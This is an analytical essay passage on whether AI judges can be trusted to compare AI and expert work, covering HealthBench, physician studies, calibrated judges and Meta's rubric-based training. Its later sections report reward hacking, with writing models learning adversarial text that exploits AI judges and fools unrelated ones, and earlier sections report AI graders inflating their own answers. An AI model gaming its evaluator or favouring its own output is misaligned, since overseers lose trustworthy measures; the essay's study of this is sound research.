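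Having physicians write the criteria is better than having a language model write them, because the standard then comes from outside the models. The AI judge only has to check whether an answer meets that standard.

### Whether the grader agrees with physicians

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's judgments against those of physicians, and Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed the physicians' judgments. In that data, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. Two physicians judged most cases, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians.

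OpenAI summarised the grader's performance with a measure called macro F1. For each verdict, "met" and "not met", F1 combines precision *P* (how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict) with recall *R* (how many of the cases that deserve the verdict receive it):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It is useful here because 77% of the physicians' judgments were "met". A grader that always chose "met" would agree with them that often, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which is well above that but far from perfect.

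Borgohain and Mariathas found that 81.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4%. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Fuller conversations might therefore make physicians agree more often, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

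These results give some support to premise (3), that the judge tracks the standard. They have little bearing on premise (4), that the judge's errors don't favour machine text, because agreement rates don't show which side the errors favour.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour their own answers when grading. Twelve models answered the HealthBench questions, then graded their own and one another's answers. The researchers compared these grades with the majority verdict of five of the models and adjusted for each grader's general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many on a 100-point scale. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, gave itself 10.9 points too many and gave GPT-5 12.5 too few. Two Llama models did not favour themselves on a measure of how often each grader wrongly passed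 an answer.

Graders were more likely to favour their own answers on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, as one would expect if bias is greater where the right verdict is less clear. But even when the criteria were clear programming tests that a computer could run, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. Pombal and colleagues compared only AI answers and used AI verdicts as the reference, so their method could not detect a preference for machine text that all the models share.

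The choice of grader can also greatly change the scores. Inspect Evals reran 250 of HealthBench's hardest conversations with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205, compared with 0.02 in OpenAI's paper, and o1 scored 0.180, compared with 0.08. Different settings and a smaller sample may explain part of the gap. Still, a HealthBench score is hard to interpret without knowing which grader produced it, and scores from different graders can't be safely compared.

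### Physicians against the models of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI also had physicians write answers, some without AI and some starting from a model's answer. Inspect Evals lists the results.

| Author | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 0.13 |
| Physicians with models from September 2024 | 0.31 |
| Physicians with models from April 2025 | 0.48 |
| Models from April 2025 alone | 0.49 |

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could improve the 2024 models' answers by editing them, but could no longer improve the answers of the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

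The score of 0.13 is implausibly low as a measure of how well physicians advise patients. It is easier to explain if the physicians were writing replies to a patient and the grader was checking them against a list. A physician who answers the question briefly and invites the patient to call back may be giving good care, but earns few points. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't usually write chat-style answers to medical questions. This is a problem with premise (2), because the physicians were experts doing a task they don't normally do.

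The same explanation makes the 0.48 ambiguous. The physicians may have found nothing in the 2025 answers worth changing, or they may have made changes that didn't raise the rubric score, such as removing a paragraph that would overwhelm a frightened reader. If that paragraph met a criterion, removing it would lower the score. OpenAI could find out by showing other physicians the original and edited answers, unlabelled, and asking which they would prefer a patient to receive.

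The change between 2024 and 2025 is better evidence than either result alone. Physicians could raise the score in 2024 but not in 2025, and whatever habits kept them from scoring well were presumably much the same in both years. The later models were therefore probably leaving out less of what physicians know to add. Scores kept rising, and OpenAI later reported 67.2% for a reasoning version of GPT-5.

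A sceptic could reply that the models were only getting better at writing answers that score well on HealthBench. Physicians' criteria are mostly sensible, so a model that learned to satisfy them would give better medical answers in many ways. But it would improve least in the areas that are hardest to write criteria for, which are often matters of judgment.

### A harder test with a better baseline

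OpenAI strengthened the human side of the comparison in HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026. It is based on clinicians' conversations with ChatGPT and covers consultations, documentation and medical research. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), an outside review, OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates, each reviewed by at least three physicians. It gave each selected task to a physician in the relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and could use the internet but not AI.

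An answer also loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 5.9 points out of 100. GPT-5.4 grades the answers.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a score of 43.7 for the physicians and 59.0 for GPT-5.4 running in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical professionals. Outside that product, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. The physicians were about level with Gemini on this benchmark, whereas they had scored far below the leading models on the first HealthBench.

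The results by type of task, from OpenMFM, show where the large lead came from.

| Task | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 42.7 | About 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

On documentation, GPT-5.4 alone was barely ahead of the physicians. The same model scored almost 30 points higher in the clinicians' version, which offers medical search and reusable templates for work such as referral letters. The model's medical knowledge cannot have changed that much, so the setup more likely led it to produce documents in the form the criteria reward. Physicians given a good template might also have scored higher. The Decoder makes the more general point that nobody knows how much of the gain comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the test.

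GPT-5.4 graded its own answers 4.4 points above the physicians'. That lead is about the size of the bonus that GPT-5 gave its own answers on the original HealthBench. The two figures come from different models and tests, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but a lead that small is weak evidence when GPT-5.4 is grading itself. Favouritism of that size would not explain the 15-point lead of the clinicians' version.

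The selection of tasks was hard on OpenAI's models. About a third of the tasks came from doctors who were trying to make the models fail, and OpenAI included difficult conversations at 3.5 times their natural rate. It rated difficulty by how its own models performed, so the selection probably favoured tasks on which those models were weak. On difficult tasks from ordinary use, the physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians were statistically tied.

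OpenAI also had doctors try the clinicians' version in 6,924 conversations before launch, and they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Without ratings of physicians' own answers, it is hard to say whether the remaining 28 or so are many. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more useful comparison, in which physicians again wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from several models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians' on every criterion and found fewer failures in them, such as missed warning signs.

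Because physicians judged the answers, this comparison is stronger evidence that AI answers are superior than any HealthBench score. But the company was testing its own product, and the physicians who wrote answers still wrote them in a form that suits a chatbot. An independent team could address both problems by repeating the comparison with messages that patients had already sent to their doctors and the doctors' replies.

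### One developer for the test, the grader and the model

In 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a paper by Vishwanath and colleagues, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, along with its *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the replies. The paper compared general-purpose models with two products made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The first version used 500 exam-style questions and 500 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers, and GPT-5 scored highest.

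One referee objected that OpenAI had developed the benchmark, the grader and the winning model, and called this "epistemic circularity". If one company decides what a good answer looks like, trains its models to give such answers and supplies the judge, its models will have an advantage even if nobody cheats and the models have never seen the questions. The referee expected this advantage to be greatest on subjective matters such as communication and how to express uncertainty. The referee also complained that no physician had rated any of the answers blind.

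Vishwanath and colleagues agreed that the risk was legitimate and made two main changes. They replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They also had 12 American physicians rate answers to 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked the hospital's private version of GPT. Three physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it.

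| System | Average physician rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.62 |
| GPT | 3.54 |
| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

Agreement between individual ratings was low, with a Krippendorff's *α* of 0.10 to 0.20 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), though most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. Averaging made the pattern clear, and all 12 physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools.

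The new panel of AI judges is a weaker answer to the objection, because its three members came from the same three model families that were competing against the clinical tools. A majority vote can overrule GPT's bias toward its own answers, but not a bias that all three share. The referee accepted the panel as a reasonable fix but said that some circularity remained, and wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence, with HealthBench as a supplement. That seems right, because only the physicians' ratings would support the paper's conclusion on their own without being open to the original objection.

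### When physicians and AI judges rate the same answers

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) soon reached the opposite conclusion about OpenEvidence. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The answers were to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, and each physician judged questions in their own specialty. On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference (the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost) of 24.7 points, compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

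Both teams used blinded physicians and still reached contradictory results, so human verdicts also call for caution. The choice of questions may explain part of the contradiction. Vishwanath and colleagues used questions that clinicians had chosen to ask a GPT model, Feng and colleagues used ones that clinicians had chosen to ask OpenEvidence, and in each study the system that had originally been asked the questions did better. Feng and colleagues also queried OpenEvidence through its programming interface, whereas the earlier team had to use its website. The mix of participants may have mattered as well. In the later study, OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers is affiliated with the company. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 1.2% completed the survey. But physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, and the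 result held, less strongly, on questions from HealthBench.

The researchers also tested AI judges directly. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini each judged the same pairs as the physicians, with the names hidden, and answered the same five questions. They mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about how the others ranked. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, averaged over the five questions. Four systems form six pairs, so *τ* converts easily into the number of pairs of systems that a judge ordered as the physicians did.

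| Judge | Average *τ* | Pairs ordered as the physicians did, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 2.8 |

A random order would get three pairs right on average. GPT-5.5 got fewer right, largely because it favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last on all five questions. It favoured them especially strongly on accuracy, where a doctor would most want a neutral judge. The three judges combined did worse than either Gemini or Claude alone.

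The margins between systems were also larger in the AI grades than in the physicians' grades. Greater consistency is enough to explain the larger margins, but it can't easily explain the different order. Someone who read only the AI verdicts would have correctly identified the best system but been wrong about how far ahead it was and which system came second. The AI judges ran with minimal reasoning, so they might do better with more. Four systems are also too few for a precise estimate of *τ*.

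Answer length probably influenced both the AI judges and the physicians. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. On completeness, the physicians gave it a win difference of 29.2 points when its answer was longer and −41.4 points when it was shorter. This may not be bias, since longer answers often do cover more.

In *The Unreliable Judges* (2026), 71 human experts and six language models evaluated free-text answers written by people and by AI. The AI judges' scores rose with an answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, while the experts' scores did not. To separate the effect of length from that of content, the researchers then shuffled the answers so that each appeared under a question it did not address. The AI judges still gave high scores to long answers, but not to short ones. Interpreting this result doesn't require agreement about what makes a good answer,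 because an answer to a different question is bad by any standard.

The researchers also directly altered the AI judges' internal activity and found that wordiness was a major cause of their preference for AI answers. Neither the experts nor the models could reliably tell which answers were AI-written, so recognising AI authorship probably doesn't explain the preference. A length penalty like the one in HealthBench Professional should reduce the effect of wordiness, but it doesn't apply to answers under 2,000 characters, and it penalises useful detail as much as padding.

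The clearest reversal comes from dermatology. In *Divergent Realities* (2025), Sengupta and Panda had ten dermatologists and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, write treatment plans for five complex cases. They anonymized the plans and put them into a common format. The ten dermatologists and an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then scored the plans from 0 to 10 using the same rubric.

| Judge | Average for dermatologists' plans | Average for AI plans | Rank of o3 among the 12 authors |
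|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dermatologists | 7.62 | 7.16 | 11th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.79 | 7.75 | 1st |

The verdicts reversed, most sharply for o3, the stronger reasoner of the two models. None of the plans were Gemini's own, so self-preference in the narrow sense can't explain the reversal. Gemini and OpenAI's models may both favour thorough, explicitly reasoned plans. The dermatologists, who were scoring colleagues' work, may also have favoured plans that resembled their usual practice. Sengupta and Panda consider a third possibility, that the AI judge detected merits in o3's plans that the dermatologists missed. Five cases and two sets of scores can't settle which explanation is right, but following the patients could, by showing whether their skin disease cleared up.

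### What 134 studies report

These studies might be unrepresentative. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026 that used AI judges for healthcare tasks. OpenAI's models served as judges in 67% of them. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compared, AI judges agreed with human experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In another set of 13, correlations between AI and expert scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

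AI judges and experts generally agreed more on matters that could be checked. An AI judge that compared statements in hospital records with their sources agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements. Agreement was 73% on the quality of mental-health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective. But the lowest rate, 66%, came from a technical task in which the judge had to decide whether a biomedical term matched a concept exactly, too broadly, too narrowly or not at all.

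Some of the high agreement figures depend on how researchers measure agreement. In one study that the reviewers describe, the AI judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A judge can easily match at least one expert when the experts disagree. In another study, the raw agreement was 80%, but Cohen's *κ*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.59 because one rating was much more common than the others.

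Agreement can also be high on ordinary cases and much lower on unusual ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its *κ* with human annotators was 0.78, but it fell to 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. This is a small-scale failure of premise (5), that a judge accurate on familiar work stays accurate elsewhere.

The healthcare review by Li and colleagues is generally optimistic, and recommends AI judges as assistants that handle routine cases and pass uncertain ones to clinicians. The evidence supports that use fairly well. It has much less bearing on claims that AI surpasses physicians, which need a judge that researchers have tested on both physicians' and AI's work. The review's list of the main ways AI judges fail includes blind spots shared by related models and mistaking fluency or a confident tone for quality.

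### Errors and outcomes

Trials that count errors or follow patients avoid most of these problems, since a missed diagnosis counts as an error however well the answer reads. One of the largest so far took place at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, in partnership with OpenAI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant over 39,849 visits. The assistant, built on GPT-4o, read the notes during the visit and warned the clinician of possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant.

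This trial is much stronger evidence of medical value than a HealthBench score, because the advice had to help a busy clinician with a real patient. It showed that clinicians with AI made fewer errors than clinicians without it, but it did not test AI against clinicians. Physicians decided what counted as an error, so the result still depends on expert judgment, though on a narrower question than which answer is better. Patients' own reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the groups.

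A language model can identify medical conditions accurately without helping the people who consult it do the same. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult a language model, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the other participants.

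People often left out details the model needed or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and newer ones are better at asking for missing information, so the gap may have narrowed. But a grader that reads a finished answer to a well-written question can't detect either problem.

Neither trial tested whether better-scoring answers lead to better health. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients with non-urgent questions to receive either an AI answer or a physician's, after checking both for safety. Physicians and AI judges would score the answers in advance, and researchers would compare those scores with who took the right dose, who needed further care and who recovered. If the AI judges' scores predicted recovery better than the physicians' did, that would be a good reason to trust AI judges in disagreements like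 the one over o3's treatment plans.

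## Correcting an AI judge with expert examples, and training against it

When an AI judge disagrees with experts, researchers can show it what experts decided about similar work and have it use those examples to judge new work. This is one form of calibration, which means adjusting an AI judge until its verdicts match expert judgments on known examples. Successful calibration supports premise (3), that the judge tracks the field's standard of quality, and the judge can then assess far more work than experts have time to read. Developers also want to use such judges to train writing models, but training a model against a judge weakens the support that calibration gave that premise.

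### How LitJudge works

Qwen3-235B rated human literature surveys far below AI ones, while matched researchers did the opposite. Zhao and colleagues then built a calibrated judge, LitJudge, which asks the same model the same five questions. Before LitJudge compares two new surveys, a program searches the researchers' earlier verdicts and adds as many as nine of them to the prompt as examples.

Three of the examples are pairs of surveys organised much like the new pair. To find them, the program reduces each survey to its headings and opening sentences, works out how the paragraphs connect, and looks for the closest matches. Three more are pairs on similar topics. For each of these six pairs, the judge reads both drafts and the researchers' answers to all five questions. The last three examples are short descriptions of research gaps from human-written surveys, which show the judge what a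 useful suggestion for further study looks like. The program picks varied descriptions so that the judge doesn't learn to reward a few fashionable ideas.

Zhao and colleagues converted LitJudge's answers into ratings, as they had done with the researchers' choices, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's *ρ*. They also tried giving the judge the same number of randomly chosen examples.

| Question | *ρ* without examples | *ρ* with random examples | *ρ* for LitJudge |
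|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.552 | 0.484 | 0.576 |
| Support for claims | 0.442 | 0.554 | 0.673 |
| Structure | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.649 |
| Research suggestions | 0.430 | 0.737 | 0.842 |
| Overall usefulness | 0.467 | 0.634 | 0.792 |

Random examples produced about half of LitJudge's improvement on overall usefulness, so giving the judge any expert verdicts at all seems to help there. But random examples made the judge slightly worse on coverage.

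Unfamiliar cases test calibration better than cases resembling the examples. Zhao and colleagues held back a fifth of the AI subfields and report that the improvement carried over to them. In their small biology pilot, LitJudge's *ρ* for overall usefulness was 0.88, against 0.59 for the uncalibrated judge.

### Where the calibrated judge puts the human drafts

A judge can have a high *ρ* and still misplace the human drafts, and the formula for *ρ* shows by how much. For *n* entries,

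*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between an entry's places in the two rankings. With the human drafts and nine AI systems there are ten entries, so *ρ* = 1 − Σ*d*²/165. The researchers put the human drafts first. If a judge puts them in place *k*, they move *k* − 1 places and the other entries must shift by *k* − 1 places in total, so Σ*d*² is at least *k*(*k* − 1).

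LitJudge's 0.792 corresponds to a Σ*d*² of about 34, so it could still have ranked the human drafts as low as sixth, which requires a Σ*d*² of at least 30 (6 × 5). Stronger models did better with LitJudge's examples. GPT-5.4 reached 0.952, so it must have ranked the human drafts third or higher, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.976, so it must have ranked them first or second. Without the examples, either model could have ranked them sixth. Calibration can apparently correct most of a misranking of human work if the underlying model is good enough. Llama 4 Maverick hardly improved, from 0.636 to 0.673.

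The ranking doesn't show what the judge learned from the examples. Human drafts won 77% of their decisive matches against AI drafts, so a judge that had only learned to spot human writing and always chose it would agree with the researchers in 77% of those matches. Checking the judge on the 208 matches that an AI draft won would reveal this, because such a judge would get nearly all of them wrong.

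A judge calibrated on expert examples also reproduces the experts' preferences. Zhao and colleagues warn that LitJudge could reinforce mainstream academic styles and discourage unusual but valuable surveys. They recommend using it to develop and screen AI systems, not to replace expert review.

### Judges trained on readers' votes

Examples in a prompt don't change the model, but with enough verdicts, researchers can train the judge. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) did this with stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where readers vote for the stories they like. It used 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. The stories in each pair were written by two people from the same premise, and one had clearly more votes.

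Votes are a crude measure of quality, so Fein and colleagues tried to remove other reasons for a story's success. They used only pairs in which the more popular story had appeared later, since an earlier story has more time to collect votes. The more popular story was longer in 65% of pairs, so they dropped pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. When they skipped that step, a small trained judge strongly preferred the longer story.

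One kind of trained judge gives each story a score *r*. Training reduces the loss

−ln *σ*(*r*<sub>preferred</sub> − *r*<sub>other</sub>)

averaged over the pairs, where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>). If the two stories have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred story leads by two points, it falls to 0.13, so the judge learns to put distance between them in the right direction.

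The best trained judges agreed with the readers' votes on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the untrained judges, agreed on 73%, and small untrained models on 56% to 60%. Training a judge to write out its reasons before the verdict lowered accuracy to 72%.

Fein and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories from 40 of the premises. A trained judge picked the best and worst story for each premise, and 46 people who compared the two chose the judge's top pick 56.4% of the time. Part of the drop from 78% is expected, because one reader's choice is noisier than a tally of votes. Still, the best and worst of many stories should be easier to tell apart than two popular ones. The judge was trained only on human stories, and its accuracy may not have carried over to machine-written ones, in which case premise (5) would fail.

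Chakrabarty and colleagues trained the writing judge in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) on different material. Fein and colleagues describe it as a mix of experts' edits of AI writing and other expert-labelled texts, most of them machine-written. A judge trained on this material learns what experts dislike in machine prose, while one trained on LitBench learns which human stories ordinary readers enjoy. Training on only one kind of text would not reveal a preference for machine writing, because that requires pairing a human text with a machine-written one.

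### Rubrics revised until the human text won

Li and colleagues at Meta used pairs of that kind. Their AI judges had usually preferred a model's paper sections to the published ones, and always did so when using a standard AI-written rubric. Meta first described the attempt to correct this in a September 2026 blog post, *Towards RL for Superhuman Text: Unslopping AI*, and published a full report in October. "Slop" is a common term for poor machine writing. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Jason Weston, announcing on social media that "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)".

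The method assumes that good published writing is better than a model's attempt at the same section. Li and colleagues began with general instructions for writing a rubric. A language model followed them to write a rubric for each missing section, and an AI judge scored the author's version and the model's. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, received the instructions, the average gap between the scores, and the cases the author had lost. It rewrote the instructions to widen the gap in the author's favour, and the process repeated. The researchers told it to do this "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", and limited the length of the instructions so that it couldn't keep adding criteria.

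They used eight papers for these revisions and five others to check the results. On those five, the model's sections scored 4.2 points higher than the authors' under the first rubrics. The authors' sections moved ahead at the fourth revision, and their lead peaked at 2.76 points at the fifth. Most of the change came from lower scores for the model's sections, which fell from an average of 7.6 to 2.7, while the authors' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

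The early rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A model could score well by squeezing a summary of the whole paper into the introduction, while authors who left the details for later sections lost points. The revised rubrics rewarded choosing what to include, writing concisely and keeping to the section's purpose. Many editors would probably agree with those criteria, which is some reason to think the revisions improved the judge.

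### Training a writer on the revised rubrics

A rubric for judging writing can also be used to train a model to write better. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed using rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning, partly because judges trained on preferences tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. Li and colleagues applied the idea to Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model. It wrote 16 versions of each missing section, a much larger Qwen model scored them against the rubric, and training made the smaller model more likely to produce text like the higher-scoring versions.

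After the first round of training, the researchers revised the rubrics again to find faults in the newly trained model, then trained it on the revised rubrics as well. They made a third set of rubrics to expose its remaining faults, but used that set only for testing. GPT-5.6 judged the final results. The published sections score 10 on each set by definition, and a writer's overall score is the lowest of its scores on the three sets.

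| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published sections | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

A small trained model scored 9.6 overall, ahead of every leading model in the comparison. It ranked first only because of the first set of rubrics, which it had trained on and the other models had not. On the third set it only tied with Claude Opus 5.5, though that set was designed to expose the trained model's weaknesses and not Claude's.

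In the second column, eight of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested scored above the published sections, even though those rubrics were supposed to favour human experts. The rubrics were good at finding the faults of one model after one round of training, but poor at telling expert writing from other models' writing. Taking the lowest of three scores hides this, because a model has to beat the human text on all three sets of rubrics to come out ahead.

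Results in other fields varied. For stories, the model continued little-read public-domain books from the middle of a scene. One round of training raised its score from 2.8 to 8.2, above the other models' best score of 6.8. This test used the same rubrics as the training, so it is weaker evidence than the third set provides for paper sections. For sections of Wikipedia articles, training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, well below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Li and colleagues think the Qwen model that judged the training was too weak for the task.

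### What the human readers compared

Li and colleagues also judged the trained model's writing themselves. They compared sections for their own papers, without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and by 19 to 1 for stories. With so few comparisons, the 95% intervals for its win rate run from about 65% to 99% for papers and from about 75% to nearly 100% for stories. Even the lower ends show a real improvement, at least to these readers' taste.

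No human reader compared the trained model's text with an expert's. The 16 wins show that the trained Qwen writes better sections than the untrained Qwen, but not how close it came to the published originals. The figure of 9.6 out of 10 is based entirely on AI verdicts, so any claim that the model now writes nearly as well as scientists is too. Li and colleagues call the human tests small and preliminary, and say the rubrics do not fully capture expert writing.

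The missing comparison would be fairly easy to make. Authors would recognise the published sections of their own papers, so the judges would have to be other specialists in the same field. The same kind of test would work for novels by little-read authors, provided the readers don't know the books.

### Rubrics chosen so that people win

Li and colleagues assumed that the human text was better and revised the rubrics until it won, so its win is not evidence that it is better. If the model's introductions had been better than the published ones, the same procedure would have searched for criteria that scored them lower, and with enough attempts it might have found some. AI-judged claims have the same circularity in the opposite direction, since models write the criteria by which models win.

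The assumption is safer for the prize-winning novelists than for the computer science papers, which an AI model had picked for their writing.

Some evidence suggests that the rubrics measure more than whether a person wrote the text. When Li and colleagues applied them to papers of low, medium and high writing quality, the human lead over GPT-5.6 was 0.37, 0.95 and 1.39 points, respectively. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, the lead would have been about the same in all three groups. But if an AI model also sorted the papers into these groups, this check isn't independent of AI judgment.

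Another of their experiments shows how a rubric can favour one particular text. When the model that wrote the rubric could see the author's hidden section, the human lead on held-out papers rose from 1.79 to 2.49 points, with GPT-5.6 as judge. Part of that larger lead presumably comes from scoring the author's section against a rubric written with that section in view.

The procedure is also better suited to reaching human quality than to exceeding it, because it ends when the rubrics can no longer be revised to score the human work above the model's. Li and colleagues compare it to a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces imitations and another learns to tell them from the real thing. Once the imitations are perfect, the second program can only guess, so it rates them as equal to the originals but no better. The trained model did score 11.3 on the first rubrics, but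 a score above 10 may mean either that it wrote better than the authors or that it had learned what the judge rewards.

### Why a judge's verdict is worth less after training

In the *β*(*q* + *b*) model, training a writer on a judge's verdicts rewards an increase in *b*, the judge's preference for machine text, as much as an equal increase in *q*, the quality gap. Even if the judge agreed with experts on thousands of ordinary texts, the trained writer instead produces texts that the judge scores highly, including ones the judge overrates.

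Selection alone has this effect. Suppose a judge's score is a text's true quality plus a random error, both are normally distributed, and the error's standard deviation is half that of quality. When a researcher picks the highest-scoring of many texts, on average a fifth of its lead in score over the typical text is error. The chosen text is still better than most. The problem gets worse when real improvements become hard to find but there are still easy ways to raise the score without improving the text.

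Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human verdicts would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" judges on the labels. When they optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

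When they optimised by picking the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed the curve

*G*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *G* is the improvement over the original model, and *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the chosen answers differ from what the model would normally write. The constant *α* is the initial rate of improvement, and *β* (which here does not stand for the judge's consistency) is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, both invented values, the peak is at 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more answers than that makes the result worse. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve was *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*), with different constants. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more labels, did less damage.

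Researchers who track only the proxy score cannot see when actual quality peaks. In Meta's experiment, the first round of training raised the score on the rubrics used for training from 8.1 to 11.0, while the score on the third set of rubrics stayed at 8.4. The score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0, partly because Kimi had designed those rubrics to find this model's faults.

Meta's stories contain a clearer sign that the judge was missing something. Sentences averaged 17 words in the human continuations and 13 in the untrained model's. After training, the model averaged 27 words per sentence and used about one and a half times as many semicolons as the human authors. Li and colleagues then added a simple program to the reward, which measured such features and favoured values close to those in human writing. Average sentence length fell to 20 words, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2.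 Long sentences are not necessarily bad, but a careful reader comparing the two versions would surely notice a difference of that size.

### Whether a different judge can catch the problem

Meta used one company's model as the judge during training and another's to judge the results. This guards against tricks that work only on the first judge, but less against errors that AI judges share.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this with a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. It used verdicts from a gold judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller judges, which then supplied the reward for training writing models. When the small judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, the writing models soon learned to exploit them. When the small judges reasoned first, the writing models scored very well even with the gold judge, but they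 had learned to produce adversarial text, which wins high scores by exploiting judges' weaknesses. This text also did well on Arena-Hard, a popular test in which an AI judge compares answers. A writing model can therefore fool judges that played no part in its training, so a high score from a new AI judge doesn't establish that the writing improved.

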